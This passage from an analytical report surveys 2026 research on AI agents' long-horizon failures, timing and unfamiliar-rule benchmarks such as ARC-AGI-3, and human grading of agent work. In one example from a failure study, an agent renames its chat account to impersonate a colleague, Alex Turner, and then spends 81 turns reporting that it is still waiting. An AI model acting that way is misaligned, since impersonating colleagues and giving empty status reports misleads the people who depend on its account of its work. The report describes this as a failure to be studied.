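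*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tests a harder version of the same problem. In it, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, used 196 tool calls to compute MD5, a procedure that scrambles a text into a fixed-length code. The tools did the arithmetic, and the model had to carry four large numbers from each round to the next without changing a digit. An agent that is 99% reliable on each call would succeed 14% of the time. On one provider's servers, the model got the exact answer in 21 of the 34 runs that finished, which implies a reliability of about 99.8% per call.

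However, another 71 runs on those servers never produced an answer, although some were development runs that the researchers had stopped. When finished runs went wrong, the model had usually mixed up the four numbers. Success collapsed if the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from the record, and restoring the same words elsewhere in the record did not help. An agent's apparent memory can therefore depend on the surrounding software as well as on the model and the length of the task.

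### Lengthening more ordinary tasks

The HORIZON benchmark, from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), lengthens tasks that look more like real work. It measures length by the intrinsic horizon, the fewest actions an ideal agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a shopping site takes eight actions, including searching, filtering by price and checking out. The intrinsic horizon is still eight if an agent clicks 50 times, because it describes the task, unlike METR's time horizon, which describes an agent.

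The researchers lengthened tasks in two ways. They added necessary steps, for example by requiring the agent to verify that a file is read-only before making it writable. They also combined several tasks into one, such as stacking some cubes and then lining up other objects without knocking the stack over. They ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on more than 700 tasks in four domains, for a total of 3,132 runs.

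| Domain | Runs | How success fell as tasks grew | Main causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 767 | Collapsed after very small extensions | Planning 75%, environment 11%, memory limits 6% |
| Operating-system commands | 2,146 | Stayed moderate until later extensions | Planning 37%, instructions 26%, environment 17%, memory limits 15% |
| Databases | 84 | Stayed moderate until later extensions | Planning 79% |
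| Simulated robot arms | 135 | Fell steeply from the first extension | Planning 95% |

The robot tasks showed the clearest drop in success. GPT-5-mini succeeded 93% of the time at the shortest level, then 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks grew. If each level had only added another job of equal difficulty, it would have succeeded 86%, 79% and 74% of the time at the longer levels. Combining the jobs made them harder, and the extra state to track is a likely reason. In one example, the arm tries to pick up a second cube while still holding the first. The agent also had to write its whole plan before the arms moved, so it could not see a mistake and correct it.

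The size of the break in the other domains is less certain. For websites and operating systems, the researchers started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had always solved in a trial run. Some of these successes were probably lucky, so part of the later drop could have happened even if the tasks had not been made longer.

Wang, Bai and colleagues say that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. Planning errors account for more than half of all failures, but memory limits account for only about 11%, nearly all of them in GPT-5-mini's runs. These figures don't show that the mix changed as tasks grew, because the paper breaks failures down by domain and by model but not by level of extension.

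A language model labelled the failures, and its labels are fairly reliable, though the researchers compared them with a person's on only 40 runs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.84 between the model and the person and only 0.61 between two people. The categories also overlap. The arm that reaches for a second cube has a bad plan, but it has also lost track of what it is holding. A large share of "planning" failures could therefore be failures to track state.

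The paper also argues that stronger models alone are unlikely to fix these problems, partly because the two models performed alike on the longest tasks. This is weak evidence, because both success rates on those tasks were too low to leave much room for a difference. HORIZON tested only two models, both from 2025, so it measures the size of the gap but not how fast it is closing.

### Hiding facts and changing them

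A task can also become harder while the best sequence of actions stays the same. Suppose an agent has to put a lipstick in a bag. If the lipstick is in plain view, this is easy. If it could be in any of several drawers, or if someone moves it during the task, the agent has more to find out even when the ideal route is no longer. Wang and Li (2026), in *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents*, describe this demand as the task-state horizon. It has three parts, all worked out from the shortest solution:

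- **Keeping:** the longest gap, in steps, between learning a fact and last needing it.
- **Finding:** the largest number of actions needed to uncover any one hidden fact.
- **Updating:** the number of needed facts that outside events change during the task.

Wang and Li built 84 simulated scenes, most of them tabletops and the rest indoor spaces with several rooms. Each scene had a normal version and six versions with interference, such as an action that fails or an object that moves. Fifteen models attempted all of them, mostly from text descriptions of what was visible at the time.

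GPT-5.5, a 2026 OpenAI model, did best, succeeding on 78% of tabletop tasks and 83% of indoor ones. More than 97% of its actions were executable, meaning that the situation allowed them. For example, a drawer must be closed and within reach before the agent can open it. But 12.2% of its tabletop actions and 10.6% of its indoor ones were redundant, repeating something it had already tried. It was less reliable at using what it had already done than at choosing actions that were possible. This difference was much larger in GPT-5.4, the previous version. On tabletop tasks, 93.6% of its actions were executable, but 47.7% were redundant, and it succeeded only 23% of the time.

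The test software made this kind of forgetting more likely because it showed agents only the current view and their last 16 actions, while the shortest solutions averaged almost 22 actions. An agent that could keep notes would probably repeat itself less. But every model had the same limit, so the limit does not explain why GPT-5.5 did so much better than GPT-5.4.

Wang and Li report that their measures of state management correlate more strongly with success than the number of actions does. Across scenes, the length of the shortest solution was only moderately correlated with success. The correlation with success was 0.69 for the share of executable actions on tabletops and −0.71 for the share of redundant actions indoors. But both shares are calculated from the agents' actions in the same runs that were scored for success. An agent that gets stuck will repeat itself, so redundancy is partly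 a symptom of failure. A fair comparison would use the three task-state horizons, which researchers can calculate before any agent starts, but the paper does not report correlations for them.

The scenes with interference are better evidence because each has a matching normal version. Hiding an object behind another lowered success by 10.4 percentage points on tabletops and 4.4 indoors. Lengthening the task by adding another object to deal with lowered success by only 4.3 and 1.2 points. These averages include seven open models that rarely succeeded at anything, so the effects on capable agents are probably larger. The results suggest that hiding state lowers success more than slightly lengthening a task does, though the comparison is imperfect because moving the obstacle also takes an action.

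Models can get state wrong even in a single step. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests whether a model can simulate an environment by predicting the result of an action. Seven leading models, with reasoning on, gave the correct state 99–100% of the time when the action changed nothing, but only 19–25% of the time when it changed something. The second figure matters more, because a model could score well on the first by assuming that nothing ever changes. Errors can't accumulate in a single prediction, so the low score points to weak world models. An agent can often avoid the problem by acting and then checking the result, unless a wrong action would have serious consequences.

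### Required length and length caused by failure

Long runs fail more often partly because failures along the way add steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) separates the required horizon, the amount of work a task needs, from the realized horizon, the amount an agent actually does. Repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80. A researcher who sorts runs by the number of steps taken would then see the failure rate rise with length, even if the required horizon had no effect.

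In one example, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. Instead it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting. Hardly any of the run's length came from the task itself.

The study traced errors through 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the larger of its two collections, the error that led to failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. That percentage depends on how long the agents continue after the error, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean that they went wrong early in the task. An error at step 10 of a 20-step task comes halfway through the task, but only an eighth of the way through the run if the agent continues to step 80.

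In 72% of the failed runs, evidence against the error appeared before the end, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Some agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem came back. No response fully removed the false information. Restoring an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs, because in most of the others the plan or the instructions were already wrong.

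These figures are less reliable than they appear. A language model annotated the runs, and the researchers have not measured how often it agrees with people on these categories. In 59% of the runs where they could compare the two, the model placed the start of the error within one step of where people placed it. The sample also contains no successful runs, so we don't know how often agents notice such evidence and recover. Some of the failures were not the agents' fault. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software nearly always submitted an answer that no agent had written.

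### From toy tasks to real work

Simple experiments can exaggerate an agent's weaknesses by taking away its tools. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested models on puzzles that require rearranging items in an exact sequence. Without tools, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 moves and 34% of those that needed 30. In the paper's fitted formula, the error rate rises from about 2% on the first move to 5% on the thirtieth, so accuracy falls faster than it would if the error rate stayed constant. Across 12 models, accuracy on these puzzles was 17–42% with reasoning alone and 76–94% with tools. In real work, an agent can usually keep track of its place by writing a program or keeping a list in a file.

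Tools help less when the false information is in the agent's understanding of the job. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests data analysis over many turns, where later questions build on earlier results. Problems specific to long runs caused 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and up to 69% of other models'. The most common problem was a correct step that used an earlier wrong result; simply forgetting was less common. Serval's model did the same when it counted correctly from a false number, as did the agent that waited for Alex Turner. Because the pattern appears in different settings, it probably carries over to real work.

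Self-conditioning may also carry over to more realistic tasks, but the evidence is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three such agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled it, with the agent repeating earlier mistakes until the run failed. An agent could also repeat mistakes because it had no better idea, so these figures are best read as upper limits.

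Together, the experiments suggest that the number of steps is a fairly weak obstacle for current agents when each step is clear and the state is easy to see. GPT-5's chains of more than 2,000 additions and the large programs that agents rebuilt in MirrorCode both support this. Length becomes a serious problem when an early error changes what the agent believes and nothing makes it check. Agents could therefore become able to do a month of work with constant, visible corrections before they can do a day of work in which they must discover for themselves that something has changed.

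There is much less evidence on whether this gap will last, because most of the experiments test models of a single generation. The two comparisons closest to a trend are encouraging, since reasoning removed self-conditioning from the adding task and GPT-5.5 repeated itself about a quarter as often as GPT-5.4 on tabletops. State tracking may therefore be improving at least as fast as other skills when the agent can access the facts. But all of these environments respond immediately and don't change until the agent acts, so they provide little evidence about work where checking the facts takes time or the facts change while the agent thinks.

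## Benchmarks built around timing and unfamiliar rules

Ordinary coding benchmarks almost entirely leave out two of the six features. The code doesn't change while the agent thinks, so timing hardly matters, and the agent uses programming languages and tools covered extensively in its training. Other benchmarks focus on these two features. In the available results, agents are far behind people when the outcome depends on acting at the right moment, but when agents have to work out the rules of an unknown game, the best score rose from under 1% to 100% between March and November 2026.

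### Short tasks that agents find hard

*OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 tasks for agents that operate a desktop computer from screenshots. To file an expense claim, for example, the agent has to read the company's policy, match receipts in an email account to bank charges, find an employee's details in an old report, and react to a new email that changes the claim. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld.

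The best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the available partial credit. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on the short tasks of the original benchmark. Within the new set, models still did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and no model in the comparison completed any that take longer than 163 minutes.

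However, many tasks that were quick for people were still hard for agents. XLANG Lab called a task hard for people if it took them more than two hours and easy if it took less than 30 minutes. A task was hard for agents if five models earned less than 30% of its points on average. Of the human-hard tasks, 76.3% were also hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of the human-easy ones. Only 11.1% of the human-easy tasks were also easy for agents.

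XLANG Lab attributes the exceptions mainly to timing and to checking images, sound or video. A person can easily close a moving pop-up or see whether an edited picture looks right, while an agent that works from occasional screenshots can do neither reliably. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on small numbers. The shares of 44.4%, 44.4% and 11.1% match four, four and one out of nine, so the human-easy group may be as small as nine tasks. Only six of the 108 tasks have a continuously changing screen, while 30 involve editing images, audio, video or 3D models. Checking such work could easily account for more of the failures than timing.

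The benchmark also distinguishes two ways an agent can be late. In a travel-booking task, a pop-up drifts across the screen. The agent correctly decides to click the close button, but by then the button has moved. In a purchasing task, a chat message changes the approval rules while the agent is reading an earlier request, and the agent keeps following the old rules. Faster thinking would help with the pop-up but much less with the purchasing task, where the agent has to check the chat again and revise what it has already done.

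GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 earned 45–46% of the points on the ten tasks whose facts change partway through, only slightly below their averages of about 49% across the whole benchmark. XLANG Lab examined individual runs and found that agents often reached the change and failed because of it, so it lists changing facts among their main weaknesses. With only ten tasks, these results are imprecise.

### Thinking while the clock runs

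*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on timing. Its agents use a simulated phone with 12 apps, and the phone's clock keeps running while the model generates text, so emails and replies can arrive before the agent has finished thinking. In one time-sensitive task, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab, waits three minutes, and orders one itself if nobody has answered.

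The table shows success rates for models from 2025. "High" and "minimal" are settings for how much GPT-5 reasons before it acts.

| Category | What the agent has to do | GPT-5 (high) | GPT-5 (minimal) | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Look up and combine many facts | 79.6% | 26.2% | 59.8% | 57.7% |
| Execution | Make many changes in the right order | 69.2% | 31.9% | 57.9% | 39.2% |
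| Ambiguity | Notice an unclear or impossible request and ask | 51.9% | 20.6% | 24.2% | 18.1% |
| Adaptability | Change the plan when something happens | 40.4% | 19.2% | 38.1% | 17.5% |
| Noise | Cope with failing tools and irrelevant events | 35.4% | 13.1% | 27.7% | 20.4% |
| Other agents | Work through agents that control the apps | 17.9% | 11.5% | 27.9% | 20.4% |
| Time | Act at the right moment | 0.0% | 5.2% | 8.1% | 7.3% |

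Time was the worst category for all four, and the only one in which GPT-5 did better on its minimal reasoning setting than on its high one. As the setting went from minimal to low to high, GPT-5's success on execution tasks rose from 31.9% to 52.7% to 69.2%, but its success on time-sensitive tasks fell from 5.2% to 2.3% to zero because the extra thinking made its decisions late.

### Whether faster inference would be enough

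To measure how much of the problem was delay, Froger and colleagues reran the time-sensitive tasks with the clock stopped while the models were thinking. GPT-5 on its high setting rose from 0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%. Stopping the clock simulates instantaneous inference, so these scores are the most that faster inference could achieve by itself. Even without the delay, GPT-5 failed about two thirds of the tasks.

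Some of those failures came from the scaffold, which allowed one action at a time even though certain tasks require several within a narrow window. Most of the rest may have little to do with speed. With thinking time removed, GPT-5 scores 34.4% on time-sensitive tasks, close to its 40.4% on adaptability tasks, where it also has to notice an event and change its plan. Agents seem to fail time-sensitive tasks partly because of delays, which engineers can shorten, and partly because they have difficulty responding to change, which faster chips can't fix.

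Partial speed-ups may also bring no benefit at first. Suppose a pop-up moves at 100 pixels per second and its close button is 20 pixels wide. An agent that aims at the centre of the button has to click within a tenth of a second of the screenshot. If the agent takes ten seconds, it misses the centre by 1,000 pixels, and if it becomes ten times faster, it still misses by 100. Its success rate would stay at zero until its delay fell to about a tenth of a second, and then jump. Developers may also use faster inference for longer reasoning, which would leave the agent as late as before.

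An agent can avoid the race in other ways. It could take two screenshots, work out how fast the button is moving, and aim ahead of it, using a small world model in place of speed. It could also plan ahead by writing a short program that watches for replies and orders the cab after three minutes, which turns the timing problem into an ordinary coding one. Planning ahead works only for events the agent can foresee. For other events, Froger and colleagues recommend adaptive computation, in which the agent makes routine decisions quickly and reasons at length only when needed. The agent would then also need the skill of judging how long it can think before acting.

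Human annotators could solve every Gaia2 task but took longer than all the models, partly because of a clumsy interface, so speed probably isn't the main reason people do better. People can track the time while doing something else, whereas the tested agents alternated between thinking and acting.

These results don't show how fast the gap is closing. Gaia2's figures are for 2025 models, OSWorld 2.0's are for mid-2026 models, and the two benchmarks share no tasks. Timing clearly lowers success, but it is not yet known whether it also slows progress.

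### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the best-known test of unfamiliar rules, deliberately leaves out timing. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run benchmarks of general intelligence, released it in March 2026. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the games are turn-based because they are meant to test reasoning, not reflexes.

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent can press up to five keys, click a cell or undo a move. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win, so it has to find out by acting. Each new level combines the rules of earlier ones or adds to them. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, only basic notions such as objects, gravity and things that chase other things. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, which are harder and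 use mostly different mechanisms.

The score compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level. If the baseline for a level is h actions and the agent needs a, the level's score is

(h / a)²

with a small allowance for beating the baseline. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs three times as many scores 11%. Thinking and calculating are free. Later levels count for more, and the foundation stops an agent that uses five times the baseline.

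The squaring makes progress look more sudden than it is. An agent that completed every level with three times as many actions as a human would understand the games well and still score only 11%. When the foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

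### The course of scores in 2026

The table gives scores on private games for some leading models. Most of the scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, but the November standard scores and both October scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Month | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
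| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Judgments about the benchmark went out of date within weeks. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that in the spring the foundation studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 to find out why both scored below 1%. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called GPT-5.6's score of 7.8% scandalous. Less than two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high in the same setup.

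The foundation had also expected that agents would need many more actions than people even after learning to win. Instead, in its adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Agents now tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person.

The rise was much faster than general progress would suggest. In the roughly five months between the March and September scores, METR's time horizons would double about one and a half times at the current pace. On a METR curve with a slope of 0.6, this would raise a success rate of 1% to about 2.5%, compared with the September score of 63%. The comparison is rough because the game score isn't a success rate and squaring makes it rise more steeply. But it suggests that agents crossed some threshold, that developers worked on this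 skill in particular, or both.

### What the adapted setup supplied

The adapted setup gave models a better memory but no information about the games. In the standard setup, the software discards a model's private reasoning after each action and carries over only its written reply, including any notes, to the next turn. When the record of the game grows too long, the software drops the oldest part.

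OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two settings. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, summarises the record when it gets too long instead of cutting off its beginning. Together, they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it generated to a sixth. The model no longer had to work out the game again before every move. OpenAI says ChatGPT and Codex use both settings.

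The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the foundation's reply that official scores leave out each company's special settings to keep comparisons between models fair. Since September, the foundation has published scores both with and without those settings.

For GPT-6 Astra, the memory setup affected scores more than reasoning effort did. In the standard setup, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on how much it reasoned. In the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9%, even at the reasoning setting labelled "none". So Astra could discover the rules in nearly every game, and it lost most of its points in the standard setup because it had to choose what to write down. In this report's terms, that loss came more from hidden state than from novelty. Similarly, success in the MD5 experiment collapsed when the software removed the model's earlier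 reasoning.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the headline score reflects the software around Astra, called a harness or scaffold. This objection is fair when comparing models but weaker when judging what agents can do. An agent in real use normally keeps its memory, so the adapted score is the better guide to its ability.

The objection applies more strongly to scaffolds that people build with particular games in mind. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one from Duke University, whose designers had seen three public games. The scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from a 30% baseline to 100%. That confirms that the surrounding software can add a lot, but a single score doesn't show how much of the gain would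 carry over to other unfamiliar settings.

### Testing what an agent has learned

Winning a game is indirect evidence that an agent understands it, because an agent can also win by luck or by trying everything. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) showed that a program that systematically mapped the possible states of the preview games did much better than the language models of the time. Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models implies that an agent good enough at deep goals must have learned how its environment works, but it doesn't establish whether a given winning agent is that good.

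Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, tested the understanding more directly. Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including a simulation of plant growth and versions of simple games. The agent first explores a world for as long as it likes, without a goal or a score. Then it faces one of three tests:

- **Prediction:** it watches a partly covered sequence and picks the right ending from six options.
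- **Change detection:** it continues in a world where one rule changes at some point, and has to report when.
- **Planning:** it has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

A set of habits that happens to win one game would be of little use in all three.

People outscored all five models, which dated from 2025, on every type of test, but the scoring exaggerates the gap. Twenty people attempted each problem, while each model had a single attempt. Warrier and colleagues used the 80th percentile of the people's scores as the human result, to allow for participants who weren't trying. On a pass-or-fail problem, this gives people full marks even if only about a quarter of them solve it.

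The differences in how people and models explored are more informative. The human participants restarted every environment at least once, then tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as in a controlled experiment where one thing changes and the rest stays the same. Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted in 31 of the 43 environments. All the models made little use of the option to do nothing and watch. In the prediction test, some models identified evidence that contradicted the rule they had learned but still answered according to that rule.

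Later agents seem better at revising wrong conclusions. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud while they played the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and compared them with published runs by language-model agents. In successful runs, agents with specialised scaffolds corrected 451 of their 593 wrong conclusions about the rules (76%), and people corrected 11 of 15 (73%). The comparison covers only successful runs, so it leaves out agents that kept a wrong idea until they lost.

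Liu and colleagues also found that people more often explored without a particular hypothesis and described rules loosely, for example by saying that an enemy "follows" them, while agents wrote down exact coordinates and distances. Agents identified 7–11% of the rules before seeing them in action, compared with 4% for people. The agents may have guessed well based on other games, or their training data may have included discussions of these public games.

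### How a benchmark becomes a training target

A benchmark for a weak skill gives developers much of what they need to remove the weakness. It defines success exactly, a program scores each attempt immediately, and the public examples show what additional training material should look like. If Wei is right that AI improves fastest on what people can easily verify, the skill should then improve quickly. Froger and colleagues built Gaia2's scoring so that developers could use it for reinforcement learning, and expect models trained this way to solve the benchmark eventually.

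The two earlier ARC benchmarks, in which the test-taker infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, show how this can happen. The best commercial model scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, according to ARC Prize. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%. ARC Prize thinks training on similar puzzles contributed to the rise. A model can generate new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on its own successful reasoning. After millions of puzzles, it will have practised something close to almost any test question.

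The foundation's evidence for this comes from one of Gemini 3's reasoning records. The puzzles represent colours as numbers, and the model matched each number to the correct colour although the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. That shows the model had seen such puzzles in training, but not how much of its score came from that.

ARC-AGI-3's designers tried to prevent a repeat by making the private games unlike the public ones, but targeted work still raised scores. Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest, where entries had to run offline on limited hardware, with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics processor. The agent tests ideas about a game in short bursts of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected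 ideas and reusable programs. Frieder also used some reinforcement learning, but none on the test games. By contrast, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a general-purpose open model, scored 5.8% on the foundation's own list in October.

The lag that such a benchmark measures may therefore be much shorter than the lag in ordinary work with the same feature. Learning the rules of an unknown game went from nearly impossible to solved within eight months, but the games come with instant feedback, actions that take little effort, and an undo key. A new employee learning how an unfamiliar office works has none of these. Novelty alone doesn't seem to keep a capability from arriving, but it may do so in work where the agent can't quickly tell whether a guess about the rules was right. Developers will find it hard to build a benchmark for such work for the same reason.

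### Whether general ability rose with the scores

Sceptics doubt that the scores reflect a broader skill. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praises Astra for building symbolic models of the games but says the key question is how robust this ability is. He expects many problems with open-ended tasks and the best results where answers are easy to verify. The foundation calls Astra a step change but acknowledges that its own games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals.

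Earlier ARC benchmarks give some support to this doubt. In November 2026, Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Its ability to infer rules from given examples was almost no help on ARC-AGI-3, where it had to find the examples itself.

There is also evidence against the narrowest sceptical view, that the models merely memorised the test. Astra did almost perfectly on private games that differ from the public ones, and used about half as many actions as the human baseline. When researchers let it write code, it built new tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened. This is close to the careful experimenting that the 2025 models on AutumnBench lacked. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6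 Sol beat a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended.

Agents have probably gained a real ability to learn closed worlds with fixed rules, partly because developers had a good way to measure it. Further tests could show how far the ability extends. If the late-2026 models also did much better on AutumnBench's change-detection tests, or on the OSWorld 2.0 tasks where agents have to recover unstated facts, targeted practice on ARC-style games would be a poor explanation for their progress.

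The foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. According to Faisal, its tasks will require inventing new ideas, not just applying known ones. Developers may find it harder to train models for such tasks, because automatic scoring would have to recognise good ideas that nobody had anticipated.

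## Work graded by people: judgment, usable code and paid projects

ARC-AGI-3 and most coding benchmarks use a program to decide whether an agent has succeeded. In most paid work, a person such as an editor, client or software maintainer decides, and may care about things the instructions don't mention. Agents usually score lower when people grade them. Forecasters need to know why, because an agent that only lacks a project's style guide should catch up much sooner than one that can't tell good ideas from dull ones.

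### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

METR's *Research Update* (2025) graded the same code both automatically and manually. METR wanted to explain why AI tools had slowed experienced programmers in one of its trials even though time horizons were growing fast. It gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, then picked one run per task at random. The automatic grade came from tests the original developers wrote. For the manual grade, a reviewer judged whether the project could merge the code (add it to the main version) without substantial extra work.

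The agent's code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but the reviewers found none of it fit to merge. They checked for five kinds of fault: missing or incorrect core functions, too few tests for the new code, missing documentation, violations of the project's formatting and typing rules, and other weaknesses in code quality. Working code often had too few tests, poor formatting or other quality problems. Because there were so few tasks, the score could have been zero even if the true merge rate were as high as about 15%.

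METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to bring the working code up to standard, about a third of the time the whole task would take. If the failed attempts saved no time, the agent would have saved about a quarter of the developers' time, minus any time they spent reading its code.

METR later ran a larger comparison, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three of the projects behind SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 pieces of agent-written code. They rejected about half of the code that had passed the tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) attributes the rejections to poor code quality and breaches of the projects' conventions. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written fixes that their projects had already merged, but METR adjusted for this. Unlike human contributors,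 the agents had no chance to respond to reviewers' comments, so some of the rejected code would probably have been accepted after one round of corrections.

If reviewers reject half of the code that passes tests, this could cause a modest delay or set a permanent limit. Suppose an agent passes the tests 80% of the time, so 40% of its work is accepted. On a METR curve with a slope of 0.6, the drop from 80% to 40% corresponds to three doublings of the time horizon, or just under 11 months at the current pace. That estimate assumes that code quality improves along with the ability to pass tests. If reviewers went on rejecting half of the working code, the agent could never get more than 50% of its work accepted. METR found that acceptance by maintainers had risen about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but it considered this result only suggestive.

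Many of the faults reviewers found seem to take little judgment to catch. A program can detect a formatting error in a second, and an agent can see how thoroughly a project tests its code by reading the existing tests. Agents could learn to check such things fairly easily once developers decided to train them to.

### METR's November 2026 update

By May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours on its old tasks unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues moved to a harder set, which also includes more open-ended work that a person has to assess. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days. On coding and optimisation tasks, agents now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

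The 3.6-month doubling time doesn't come from joining the old horizons to the new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours on the old suite in February. Doubling every 3.6 months from there would have taken the best horizon to about 68 hours by November, two and a half times the 27 hours measured on the new suite. The new tasks are probably harder for their length than the old ones, so a 27-hour horizon on them may represent more ability than the same horizon on the old suite.

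Two of the open-ended tasks test skills needed for AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, but press accounts differ on whether any were.

The task is demanding because a useful evaluation has to measure something that METR's existing ones miss, be hard to cheat on, and be neither trivial nor impossible for current models. An agent can check the difficulty by trying its design on a few models. But whether METR needs the evaluation depends on what its staff have already tried and what they plan to do next, and the agent may not have access to that information.

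In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The task supplies the whole argument, so missing facts are a less likely explanation. But there is no answer key, and even good judges disagree. If two experts' scores correlate at 0.6, a perfect judge's scores would correlate with either expert's at only about 0.77. A model's score on such a test is therefore hard to interpret without a human score for comparison, which METR had.

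The contrast between checkable and open-ended work also appears within a single model. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

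METR has since made such work a regular part of its testing. To test Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a test of conceptual reasoning. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. This is some evidence that progress on such tasks hasn't stopped, but it doesn't establish that progress is as fast as on coding.

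### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI graded agents on jobs its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In February, its researcher Anson Ho had tried to hand parts of his job to AI, which failed every task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) expanded this into five categories of work. For each task, they listed the requirements an employee's work would have to meet, then checked how many each model's work met. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely leave the task to the model.

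In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with average scores of 65%. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer versions of both. None met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

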